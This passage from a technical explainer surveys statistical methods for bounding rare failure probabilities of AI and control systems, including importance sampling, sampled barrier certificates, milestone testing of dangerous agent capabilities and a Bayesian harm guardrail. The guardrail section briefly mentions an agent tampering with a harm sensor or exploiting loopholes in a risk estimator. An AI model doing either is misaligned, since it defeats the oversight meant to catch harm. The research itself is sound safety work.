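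For software, the aviation standard DO-178C instead regulates development and checking. The worse the possible consequences of a failure, the more checks it requires. At the strictest level, developers have to trace code to written requirements and run tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard doesn't derive a failure rate from these checks. It gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

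Aircraft are therefore an awkward precedent for guaranteed safe AI. The famous number does not cover the part of the aircraft that most resembles an AI system. The checks used in its place are also hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody wrote its weights to meet particular requirements. Bensalem and colleagues add that individual neurons have no clear meaning, so measuring how much of a network the tests exercised may reveal little about its safety.

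### Making failures more common

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by simulating failures more often than they occur and correcting for the difference. Suppose a storm hits one in a million of the cart's trips, and the cart fails only in storms, 40% of the time. The true failure probability is 4 × 10⁻⁷. A developer simulates 1,000 trips with a storm in half of them and sees about 200 failures. Each counts as 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a failure, because the simulation made storms 500,000 times as common. Averaging these weighted failures over all 1,000 trips gives about 4 × 10⁻⁷, with a margin of error of about 12%. Plain sampling would need about 600 million trips for the same precision.

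The altered distribution, here the one with many storms, is the *proposal distribution*. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), an optimal proposal would eliminate the estimate's random error. It would generate only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. But a developer would need to know the failure probability already to construct this proposal, and learning the proposal from data requires many examples of failure.

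A poor proposal can miss a failure mode completely. Suppose the cart's position sensor also freezes on one calm trip in 100,000, and the cart then always fails. This raises the true failure probability 26-fold, to just over 10⁻⁵. Half of the developer's 1,000 trips are calm, so the study has only a 0.5% chance of including a frozen sensor. Out of 200 such studies, about 199 will give an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ with the same small margin of error. The other will contain a failure with a weight of 2 and give an estimate of 0.2%, nearly 200 times too high. The method is unbiased because the average over many studies is correct, but almost every study greatly underestimates the failure probability.

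Searches for failures easily produce proposals like this. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) warns that they may converge on a single failure mode, whereas an efficient proposal often has to cover several. Long runs make the problem worse because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the average squared weight is 1.1 for each step, the average squared weight of a 100-step run is almost 14,000. The number of variables therefore matters here, although it doesn't in plain sampling. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the problem's dimension unless the proposal is well designed.

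*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output in response to a fixed prompt. The method samples from a copy of the model that has been trained to produce the rare output more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. The team tested it on more than 300 events with known reference probabilities, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training.

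The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16 for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. Yang and colleagues also warn that stable weights among the observed samples don't show that the copy covers every route to the event. Poorly covered routes would have the largest weights and be the least likely to appear in the sample.

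Limiting the weights can turn such an estimate into a PAC guarantee. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this with a *defensive mixture*, which draws a fixed share of the samples from the original distribution. In the storm example, this caps the weights at about 2. But a fault that occurs on 0.6% of calm trips would have a 5% chance of not appearing in the 500 calm trips. Without further knowledge, the 95% bound therefore can't be below 0.6%. That is 15,000 times the estimate and twice the bound from 1,000 trips without a failure in ordinary weather.

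No proposal avoids this, because probabilities add up to 1. Making some trips more common makes others rarer, and the failures could be among the rarer ones. If a guarantee has to hold wherever the failures are, importance sampling needs at least as many runs as plain sampling. It can lower the guaranteed bound only if the developer knows where failures cannot occur, for example from a proof that the cart is always safe in calm weather.

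### Splitting a failure into stages

*Multilevel splitting* instead divides a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose one trip in 100 takes the cart four metres from the centre line, one in 100 of those continues to six metres, and the same fraction continues from six to eight and from eight to ten. The probability of reaching ten metres is then 10⁻⁸. The program simulates 10,000 trips and saves the state of the roughly 100 that reach four metres. It starts 10,000 new runs from these saved states, saves those that reach six metres, and so on. After 40,000 runs, it multiplies the four observed rates and gets an estimate with a standard error of about 20%. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 billion runs for the same precision.

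The saved states have to represent every way of reaching the next stage. Suppose one in 10,000 of the trips that reach four metres does so because the steering has jammed, and all of those jammed trips go on to leave the region. The true failure probability is then about 10⁻⁶, but 100 saved states will usually include none with jammed steering, so the program still reports 10⁻⁸.

Developers use a similar idea to test whether AI agents can carry out dangerous tasks. They divide a task into milestones and let the agent attempt each one from a prepared starting point. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test by Phuong and colleagues in which two Gemini 1.0 models attempted a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten attempts at every milestone. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failed attempts at the complete task would show only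 that the agent succeeds less than 8.8% of the time. If the milestones are independent, 40 failures spread evenly over them lower the bound to 8.8% to the fourth power, or about one in 16,600.

A deployed agent can try again, so the risk depends on how much progress it loses after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single milestones the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, a formula gives a limit of 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit based on the same test record is only ten.

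All these figures depend on the assumption that the success rates measured from prepared situations are upper limits on the agent's chances in real use, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Suppose there are four milestones, and the agent finds the right approach and passes all of them in one campaign out of ten, but otherwise passes none. Separate tests would show a 10% success rate at each milestone, and multiplying these rates would give one in 10,000, even though the agent completes the task in one campaign out of ten. Yanambaka Venkata's team states this assumption, but the milestone test doesn't check it.

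### Choices without probabilities

Sampling needs a probability for everything that can happen, but a nondeterministic world model doesn't assign probabilities to some choices. According to D'Argenio and colleagues, many statistical model checkers implicitly make such choices uniformly at random. In the forklift example, a tool that blocked the cart's path in half the runs would report a failure probability of about 1.5% instead of the worst case of 3%. The error can be much larger if failure requires a particular combination of choices. If the forklift's driver makes 20 left-or-right decisions and only one sequence traps the cart, random decisions produce that sequence in about one run in a million, while a driver who wants to trap the cart can do so every time.

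If there are few possibilities, the developer can test each one separately. For ten possible parking spots, about 5,300 failure-free runs per spot are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1% in every case. But a driver who can react to the cart follows a *strategy* that specifies a decision for every situation. With two options in each of 50 situations, there are 2⁵⁰ strategies, and the number doubles with each further situation. Testing them all is as infeasible as checking every state.

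D'Argenio's team samples the strategies too. Each strategy is a 32-bit number. Whenever the simulation reaches an open choice, the program hashes this number with the current state and uses the result to pick an option. The same strategy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, without the program having to store a table of decisions. The program estimates each strategy's outcome from many runs and keeps the best results.

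This kind of sampling works well for a planner who wants a good strategy, since any strategy found shows what is achievable. A safety verifier needs an upper bound on the worst-case failure probability, but the most dangerous strategy in the sample gives only a lower bound, because an untested strategy may be worse. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of their sampling method.

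One can also rule out the adversary by assumption. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* assumes that an agent's tools fail independently of what attackers do, and leaves testing this assumption to others. It is better, when possible, to prove which adversarial choice is worst. If the system is monotone, for example, the worst choice may be the largest disturbance at every step. The developer can then fix that choice in the simulator and sample only the events that have probabilities.

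## Certificates checked only on samples

Exhaustive checks of neural certificates rarely get beyond about six state variables unless the system has a helpful structure. Random tests don't have this limit, so several teams have trained a barrier function or a similar certificate and tested its conditions only at randomly drawn points. This has worked for systems with eight or ten variables, sometimes in under a second. But a barrier function proves safety only if its conditions hold everywhere, and random tests can show only that they hold at nearly all points from the distribution sampled.

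### How many samples a certificate needs

Training fits a certificate to its samples, so passing a check on those samples is weaker evidence than passing one on new samples. The *scenario approach*, which Calafiore and Campi developed for designing control systems, is a way to calculate how much weaker.

Suppose we want a strip of the yard that contains the cart's path on nearly every trip. We record 1,000 random trips and put the strip's edges at the furthest points the cart reached on the left and on the right. The next random trip leaves the strip only if it goes further left or further right than all the recorded trips. Each of the 1,001 trips is equally likely to be the one that goes furthest left, so the chance that it is the last one is 1/1,001, and the same is true for the right. The chance that the next trip leaves the strip is therefore at most 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, whatever the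 wind is like.

At most two trips fixed the edges of the strip, so deleting the other trips would not change it. *Convex* optimisation problems, in which any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, generally have this property. If such a problem has d adjustable parameters, at most d samples determine the solution. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) calls these samples the support set. After N samples, the probability that a new sample violates the solution is, on average, at most d/(N + 1).

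This is an average over all the sample sets the developer might have drawn, and some sets are worse than others. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use a standard formula that allows for bad luck. With confidence 1 − β, the solution fails on at most a fraction ε of new cases if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this comes to about 4,763 samples. Higher confidence again requires relatively few more, since reducing β by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹², adds only about 2,763.

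With too few samples, a solution can fit them all and still fail often. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates this with random constraints in the plane, each defined by a line that touches a circle. The best point that satisfies five sampled constraints violates 20% of new ones. This rate is unsurprising, since the bound on the average rate for two parameters and five samples is 2/6, or 33%.

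The formula includes the term d because the same samples are used for training and testing. A developer who tests the finished certificate on fresh samples can use the zero-failure bound from the previous section, which requires only 1,375 samples with no failures for the same ε and β and also works for problems that aren't convex. The scenario approach is therefore most useful when samples are hard to obtain. It is also easy to make mistakes when reusing samples. Wu and colleagues found that the guarantee in a 2020 theorem, by a team that included two of them, was invalid because the argument used the same random samples at two stages.

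A neural network is not convex in its weights, so the formula doesn't cover ordinary training. Developers can get around this by training the network and then freezing all layers but the last. The certificate is then a weighted sum of fixed functions, and each sampled condition is a linear inequality in the weights.

The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a certificate with ten adjustable weights needs about 4,763 samples whether the system has two variables or 200. But systems with more variables tend to need more complicated certificates. Wu and colleagues used polynomials with 2ⁿ adjustable coefficients for n state variables, so at fixed ε and β their method needed 15,053 samples for two variables and 114,253 for seven. For 20 variables, the same method would need about 840 million.

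### The gap between states and runs

In a hypothetical chemical plant with 20 tanks, the level in each tank, from empty to full, is one state variable, and the controller keeps every tank less than half full. The plant therefore always stays in a box half as wide as the state space on every axis. This box takes up (½)²⁰ of the total volume, or slightly less than one millionth. If a barrier condition fails everywhere in the box and holds everywhere else, there is a 38.5% chance that a million uniform samples will all miss the box and the certificate will pass. The condition does hold in more than 99.999% of states, but the plant never visits any of them.

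A failed condition means only that the proof doesn't apply, so the plant may still be safe, but the certificate gives no reason to think it is.

The same problem can occur with a single variable. On a windless day, the cart halves its distance from the centre line every second, so it is within five centimetres of the line after eight seconds, wherever it started. This band is only 0.5% of the safe region's width, but if a condition fails only there, it fails on every trip of eight seconds or more.

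Adding up the risk over time doesn't close the gap. Suppose a one-step condition fails in at most a fraction ε = 0.001 of states and a trip lasts 1,000 steps. The step-by-step bounds add up to 1,000 × 0.001, or 100%, which guarantees nothing. A 0.1% bound for the whole trip would require ε = 10⁻⁶, or about 48 million samples with ten parameters. Even then, the sum is valid only if the system's state at each step follows the distribution the samples were drawn from. If some states are R times as likely in operation as in the sample, the chance of hitting a violation can be as high as R × ε per step, and R is at least a million for the plant.

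In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) ran both an exhaustive check and a sampled one on the same family of systems. These systems are *stochastic differential equations*, meaning that random noise disturbs them continuously. The certificate is a continuous-time version of the reach-avoid supermartingale, so its value must fall on average until the system reaches its target.

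The exhaustive method divides the state space into cells and bounds the worst violation in each. It trains the network on these bounds and splits cells whose bounds are too loose. Once the total violation is zero, the certificate is a proof. The sampled method draws up to a million states and chooses the last layer's weights so that all the conditions hold at each sampled state. Its confidence is 1 − 10⁻⁹.

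| State variables | Exhaustive: time | Cells | Proved success probability | Sampled: time | Conditional success probability | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 s | 607 | 0.95 | 92 s | 0.999991 | 0.013% |
| 3 | 11 min | 7,319 | 0.95 | 93 s | 0.99991 | 0.013% |
| 4 | 71 min | 61,228 | 0.95 | 31 s | 0.99991 | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 | 0.95 | 31 s | 0.999 | 0.0056% |
| 10 | Not attempted | – | – | 94 s | 0.999994 | 0.013% |

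The value of ε is the same for two variables as for ten because it depends on the width of the network's last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons in both cases. For four and five variables, that layer had only 16 neurons. Without the final adjustment of the weights, every certificate violated a condition at one or more sampled states.

The 0.95 success probability is proved, and the team had set it in advance as a target. The sampled certificates' higher probabilities hold only if the conditions also hold in the part of the state space that the samples missed, as Kong and colleagues explain. They describe the sampled method as "allowing a small chance of violation", but this is the chance that a state drawn from their sampling distribution violates the conditions, not the chance that a run of the system fails.

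In ten dimensions, the part that the samples miss can be wide even if its volume is small. The unsafe region occupies a billionth of the volume, so a million uniform samples would almost certainly miss it. The team therefore drew 10% of the samples from each of the starting, target and unsafe regions and 70% from everywhere else. An ε of 0.013% then allows violations in up to about 0.019% of the remaining volume. A box of that volume is 42% as wide as the state space on every axis, enough to contain the straight path from the starting region to the target.

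Wu and colleagues limit their claim to a single step. Their method uses only observed transitions from one state to the next, so the developer needs no model of the system or its disturbances. They tried to certify, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that at least 95% of the states in the safe region, by volume, have at least a 95% chance of leading to another safe state. The basic version of the method succeeded on five of nine test systems.

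Wu's team suggests applying this guarantee again at every step, because the current state is probably among the good 95%. But the state depends on the previous steps, so the system may spend all its time among the bad 5%. The team's reasoning would be correct if each step started from a random point of the safe region. Even from a good state, the guarantee allows a 5% chance of leaving the safe region, and a system with that chance at every step would have only a 0.6% probability of staying safe for 100 steps. The team acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee the safety of every trajectory, and considers such a guarantee infeasible for random systems with unknown dynamics.

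A sampled check can also be more informative than an exhaustive one. In one of the paper's examples, extreme disturbances can push the system out of the safe region, so no barrier function can prove that it always stays inside. But the largest disturbances are seven standard deviations from the mean, and the system stayed inside in all of a billion simulated steps. The system passed the sampled check, which was a reasonable result for a claim about probability.

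### A margin that covers the gaps

A Lipschitz constant can extend a guarantee from nearly all states to all states. Take the function from the earlier grid example, which changes by at most 0.1 when every variable changes by at most 0.01. Suppose the developer requires it to be at least 0.1 at every sample. If it were negative at some state, it would be below 0.1 throughout a cube 0.02 wide around that state. The states where it is below 0.1 would then have a volume of at least 0.02ⁿ for n variables (less near the edge of the space). If the scenario bound ε is smaller than that volume, then with confidence 1 − β the function is not negative at any state.

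This removes the gap between states and runs, but the number of samples again grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, because ε has to shrink in proportion to 0.02ⁿ. With ten parameters and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires at least 119,000 samples for two variables, 7 × 10¹¹ for six and 10²² for twelve. Each figure is about 48 times the number of points the grid needed, because random points overlap and leave gaps.

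Rickard and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on a model of an electric motor with two state variables. They needed 257,149 samples and 12 minutes to certify, with 99% confidence, that the motor is safe for every starting state. On a system with four variables, 10¹⁹ samples would have given only 10⁻³⁰ confidence. The developer also has to know the Lipschitz constant. The team estimated it from data for the four-variable system, and the guarantee would be invalid if the estimate were too low.

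### Sampling whole trajectories

The other way to close the gap is to sample runs instead of states. The developer draws random starting states, simulates the system from each, and requires the certificate's conditions to hold along every trajectory. The resulting bound applies directly to the next run. In the chemical plant, the first simulated run would pass through the box and reveal the violation.

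The bound applies only to new trajectories from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If every simulated trip started within a metre of the centre line, the bound doesn't cover a cart that starts five metres from it.

Rickard and colleagues train all the layers of a network on 1,000 such trajectories. The scenario formula doesn't apply because the problem isn't convex, so they count how many trajectories influenced the result. The program keeps a list of trajectories, initially empty, and normally adjusts the network to reduce the worst violation on the list. It adds another trajectory only if that trajectory has a violation at least as bad and would push the network in a conflicting direction. Training on the list alone would produce the same network, so the remaining trajectories work like an independent test that the network has passed. The shorter the list, the lower the bound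 on the probability that a new trajectory violates the conditions.

If the network still violates the conditions on some trajectories, the program removes the listed ones from the training data and starts again. The removed trajectories count towards the final list, so a certificate that is hard to train gets a higher bound.

For the electric motor, this method used 1,000 trajectories and took less than a second. It certified with 99% confidence that at most 1% of new trajectories violate the conditions, which is much weaker than a claim about every starting state. For the four-variable system, the bound was 2%, with 99.999% confidence.

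A simulated trajectory records the state only at certain times, and a real system could become unsafe between them. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, account for these gaps with a Lipschitz margin proportional to the time between records. This margin is practical because it only has to cover gaps in time, and the number of gaps doesn't grow with the number of state variables. The developer still has to know how fast the system and the certificate can change.

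Lin and Bansal also simulate whole trajectories, but they adjust only one number, a threshold δ. They start with DeepReach, the network that replaces the grid in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It assigns each state a value, which should be positive only if good steering can avoid a collision. Because the network makes errors, they look for a δ above which its values can be trusted.

1. The program draws 75,683 random starting states with values above the current threshold.
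2. It simulates a full run from each state, using the steering commands that the network implies.
3. If any runs fail, it raises the threshold to the highest value among the failed starting states and draws a new batch.
4. It stops when a whole batch is free of failures, which took three or four rounds in practice.

The batch size follows from the scenario formula with d = 1, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The team applied the method to three cars that must avoid each other (nine variables) and to a landing rocket (six variables). The correction for the cars removed 26% of the states that the network had classified as safe. Of a million new starting states in the corrected set, about five still led to a collision. The rocket had the same failure rate. Both rates are far below the 1,000 failures per million that the guarantee allows, but the "safe" set for the cars still contains states from which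 they crash.

The correction is the same for all states, so a large error in one region can remove safe states everywhere else. To show this, Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training early on a three-variable example. When they sorted its states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the certified set grew by 35%.

### Labelling regions of inputs

Marzari and colleagues sample the inputs of a neural network instead of the runs of a system. Their program, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 random inputs from a box. It labels the box safe if the network's output is acceptable for all of them, and unsafe if the output is unacceptable for all of them. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half the same way, down to a minimum size. With 99.9% confidence for all the boxes together, at most 0.5% of the inputs in each "safe" box produce unacceptable outputs.

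| Network | Inputs | Share labelled safe | Safe share by another method | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact count, 3.9 hours) | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 97.5% | 99.3% (a million samples) | 27 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.7% | 67.6% (a million samples) | 61 s |

In all three cases, ε-ProVe labelled a smaller share as safe than the other method found, so it erred on the cautious side overall. But with five inputs, a smaller box with 0.5% of the original's volume can be 35% as wide as the original on every axis, and with 22 inputs it can be 79% as wide. The robot's sensors could produce inputs from that smaller box most of the time. For two networks, ε-ProVe labelled the entire input region safe, and an exhaustive verifier confirmed that neither had any unsafe inputs there, which the sampled guarantee alone could not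 do.

### What a certificate adds to counting failures

A developer who wants only a bound on the probability of failure can simulate the same trajectories and count the failures, without training a certificate. Rickard and colleagues used both methods, training a certificate and counting failures directly, with 1,000 trajectories and 99.999% confidence.

| Property | State variables | Bound from certificate | Bound from counting | Time for certificate | Time for counting |
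|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | 2 | 2.6% | 1.1% | 4.4 hours | 2.5 s |
| Avoid the unsafe region | 2 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours | 6 s |
| Both | 2 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 4.1 hours | 6 s |
| Avoid the unsafe region | 8 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Avoid a larger unsafe region, which some runs enter | 2 | 38.7% | 3.8% | 9 hours | 4.4 s |

Counting gave a tighter bound than the certificate in every example. In the last one, the true failure rate was about 1.3%. The certificate's bound was about 30 times that rate, and the bound from counting was about three times that rate.

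There are two reasons for this. A trajectory that satisfies the certificate's conditions is always safe, but a safe trajectory may violate them, so violations are at least as common as failures. The certificate's bound must also account for the certificate being trained on the data used to test it. Rickard's team finds that the difference becomes small with enough trajectories, but it doesn't reverse.

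The certificate also depends on the assumption that its value is zero or less in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. The program tests this only at a fixed set of points that the team considers dense enough. If the assumption failed anywhere between those points, the certificate would be invalid for all trajectories, but the bound from counting would still hold.

Counting failures in random tests would also have been enough for the other guarantees about runs and steps. The last batch in Lin and Bansal's method has 75,683 new runs without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, this limits the failure probability to 0.05% at the same confidence, half the limit from the scenario formula. Wu and colleagues guarantee that at most 5% of states have more than a 5% chance of leaving the safe region in one step. This follows if a random one-step test has at most a 0.25% chance of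 leaving, since the chance would otherwise exceed 5% × 5%. About 5,520 tests without a failure establish this for any number of variables, whereas their certificate for a system with six variables took 63,053 samples.

So a regulator who only needs a failure probability should ask for a count of failures on random samples. A certificate or a learned value function adds information about where the system is safe. Testing a million random inputs can show that about two thirds of the navigation network's input region is safe, but a robot can't use that figure to decide whether to trust the network now. With the labelled boxes, it can look up its current input. Similarly, an operator can use the threshold in Lin and Bansal's method to choose which states to start from.

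Rickard and colleagues want to use certificates to design controllers in future work. But a filter that overrides unsafe commands, for example, would change the system's trajectories, so the developer would have to sample again with the filter on.

A sampled certificate can also become a proof later. If an exhaustive check confirms its conditions in every state, the same function guarantees safety from every starting state it covers, usually for unlimited time. No number of clean runs can give that guarantee. Developers who plan such a check can first use sampling to discard bad candidates with little computation, since one sample that violates the conditions is enough to reject a candidate.

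## Estimates correct only in the limit or by heuristic argument

The bounds in the last two sections needed independent random draws from a known distribution, and a verifier can't always get them. Suppose the yard has only a few weeks of weather records. Many descriptions of the wind fit these records, and the developer wants the cart's failure probability averaged over all of them, weighted by plausibility. A program can easily calculate how plausible one description is relative to another, but to draw one at random with the right probability, it would generally have to add up the plausibility of every description, which runs into the curse of dimensionality again.

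Some programs approximate such averages with an error that provably approaches zero as computing time grows. Dalrymple and colleagues accept these asymptotic guarantees, especially where nobody can find a proof certificate or formally define the harmful behaviour. Newer work estimates failure probabilities from a neural network's weights, assuming that the network's parts behave independently unless someone shows otherwise.

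### Samplers and missing modes

Like the program that missed the storms, *Markov chain Monte Carlo* programs make small random changes to their current description. They accept every change that makes the description more plausible, and accept a change that makes it a tenth as plausible with probability 1/10. If this walk can reach every description, the average failure probability along it converges to the right answer.

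The estimate becomes unreliable when the plausible descriptions form separate clusters, or *modes*, with implausible ones in between. Suppose the walk starts in a mode where the cart never fails, and all the harm lies in a second mode that the walk enters with probability 10⁻⁸ per step. The chance that it hasn't entered the second mode after a million steps is (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000, or about 99%, in which case the estimate is still zero.

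Suppose also that the second mode has 1% of the total probability and that the cart always fails there, so the right answer is 1%. A walk that enters this mode so rarely must also leave it rarely to spend 1% of its time there, and each visit lasts about a million steps on average. The one run in 100 that finds the mode within its first million steps gives an average estimate of 37%. A developer would need about 300 million steps for a 95% chance of finding the mode, and about 20 billion for an estimate that is typically within a tenth of the right answer.

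A common check is to run several walks and compare their estimates. But if 100 walks of a million steps each start in the first mode, there is a 37% chance that none of them reaches the second, in which case every estimate is zero. Different starting points help only if at least one is near the second mode. A proof that the walk's position stops depending on its starting point within a known number of steps would solve the problem, but mathematicians have such proofs mainly for distributions with a single peak, where the problem doesn't arise.

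*Sequential Monte Carlo* moves a population of candidates at once. It starts from a distribution that is easy to sample, such as all descriptions of the wind before seeing the records, and then adds the records one by one. After each record, it copies the candidates that fit well, deletes those that fit badly and changes the survivors slightly. The estimate converges as the population grows. But as in multilevel splitting, copying only multiplies existing candidates. If one initial candidate in 100,000 lies in the region that leads to the second mode, a population of 1,000 has a 99% chance of starting without any.

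Developers can also train a neural network to output candidates with the right probabilities. Training is slow, but the finished network produces samples almost instantly. Its distribution is exactly right if the training error is zero for every possible candidate. But training measures the error only on candidates that the program has tried, so a mode it never tried adds nothing to the measured error. Drawing more samples from the finished network doesn't help, because their average converges to the average under the network's distribution rather than the intended one.

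### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Even when the sampler works perfectly, an average over theories can hide a danger, because a theory that predicts disaster gets little weight if it is only slightly plausible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose bounding the harm with the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Their guardrail would check each action just before an AI takes it and block the action if the bound is too high. Four of the seven authors, including Bengio, are affiliated with LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit.

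A *theory* here is a complete probabilistic account of what the AI will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. The developer gives every theory a prior probability. To get each theory's *posterior* probability, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the theory assigned to the actual observations, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three theories of the wind remain before a trip.

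| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Gusty | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Stormy | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The average prediction is the sum of the last column, about 0.6%. Bengio's team instead picks the theory with the largest product, here the stormy one, and uses its 50% prediction as the bound.

This bound can't be too low once the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so it must predict at least as much harm. The team proves that the true theory's posterior eventually becomes the highest and stays so, provided that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the theories are distinct and form a countable list, and the true one is on the list with a positive prior. But the theorem doesn't give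 the number of observations needed, so a developer with a million observations can't tell whether the bound already holds. Further assumptions about the theories can give a rate of convergence.

An AI's observations usually aren't independent, since its own actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but Bengio and colleagues prove that its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. One divided by that posterior is a supermartingale, so by the gambler's argument, the chance that it ever grows 100-fold is at most 1%. With at least 99% probability, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below a hundredth of its prior.

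The guardrail can rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any kept theory predicts. In the table, α = 5% removes the stormy theory and gives a bound of 1%, while α = 0.5% keeps it and gives a bound of 50%. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at all times and for all actions.

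This is much stronger than convergence, because it holds from the first observation. But α has to be very small. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the developer wants 99% confidence, α must be below 1 in 100,000. The developer doesn't know which theory is true, so α has to be small enough for the least probable theory they want to protect against. A simpler version of the theorem, which maximises the product as before, divides the result by δ times the prior. This multiplies the result by 100,000 in the same example, so the bound is usually vacuous.

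The team tested its guardrails on a simulated slot machine that explodes if it pays out too much, to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. The machine had ten levers, with 1,024 equally probable theories about their payouts, and an episode lasted at most 25 pulls. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, so the machine rarely exploded but also earned little. With α close to 1, it exploded often. For levers with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated the risk, even though its bound held for most levers. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 1 in 20,000, which is at the cautious end of the range. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the permitted risk was 10% per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

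The cautious maximum has an advantage when the data can't distinguish between two theories. For example, one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when a sensor records harm, and both fit the data equally well as long as the sensor works. With a low enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

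All of these proofs assume exact posteriors. A computer can update 1,024 theories exactly, but a realistic list would be far too long. Bengio and colleagues suggest approximating the posterior with trained networks and Monte Carlo methods. The guarantee then depends on the theories that these methods are most likely to miss. Even an ideal sampler, which draws independently from the exact posterior, needs about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of drawing a particular theory whose posterior probability is 1 in 100,000. If that theory is true and the others predict less harm, a guardrail that misses it underestimates the risk.

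The team says that approximating the list of remaining theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. Its open problems include correcting for the approximation error and stopping the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. Another is that a full theory of the world may be too large to compute with, in which case the proofs would have to work with partial explanations.

### Presuming independence

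The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wants to estimate how often a network fails by analysing its weights, even if no sample contains a failure. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. The centre supported Gross's work on compact proofs, which had to allow for the worst case in the unexplained part of a network. A *heuristic argument* instead relies on the presumption that this part behaves like random noise.

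The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, gives the example of a network that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming this by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

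The presumption of independence is provisional. The estimate stays at 10⁻¹⁸ until someone points out that the three conditions all depend on the same internal signal and so always occur together. It then rises to 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Like an unvisited mode, an unnoticed correlation produces a low estimate with no sign that something is missing.

The centre wants estimates to be *mechanistic*. It has not formally defined the term, but the main idea is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, because a network may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Suppose a network with n binary inputs outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler estimates its average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator that starts with an estimate of 0 raises it only to 100/2ⁿ, because it has found nothing in the network's structure to suggest that the other inputs behave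 the same way.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test of these ideas in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. They tried to estimate the probability that a model would rank a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens for which this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

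The reference values came from running each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. The rarest target tokens occurred only about four times, so their reference values are uncertain by about half. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

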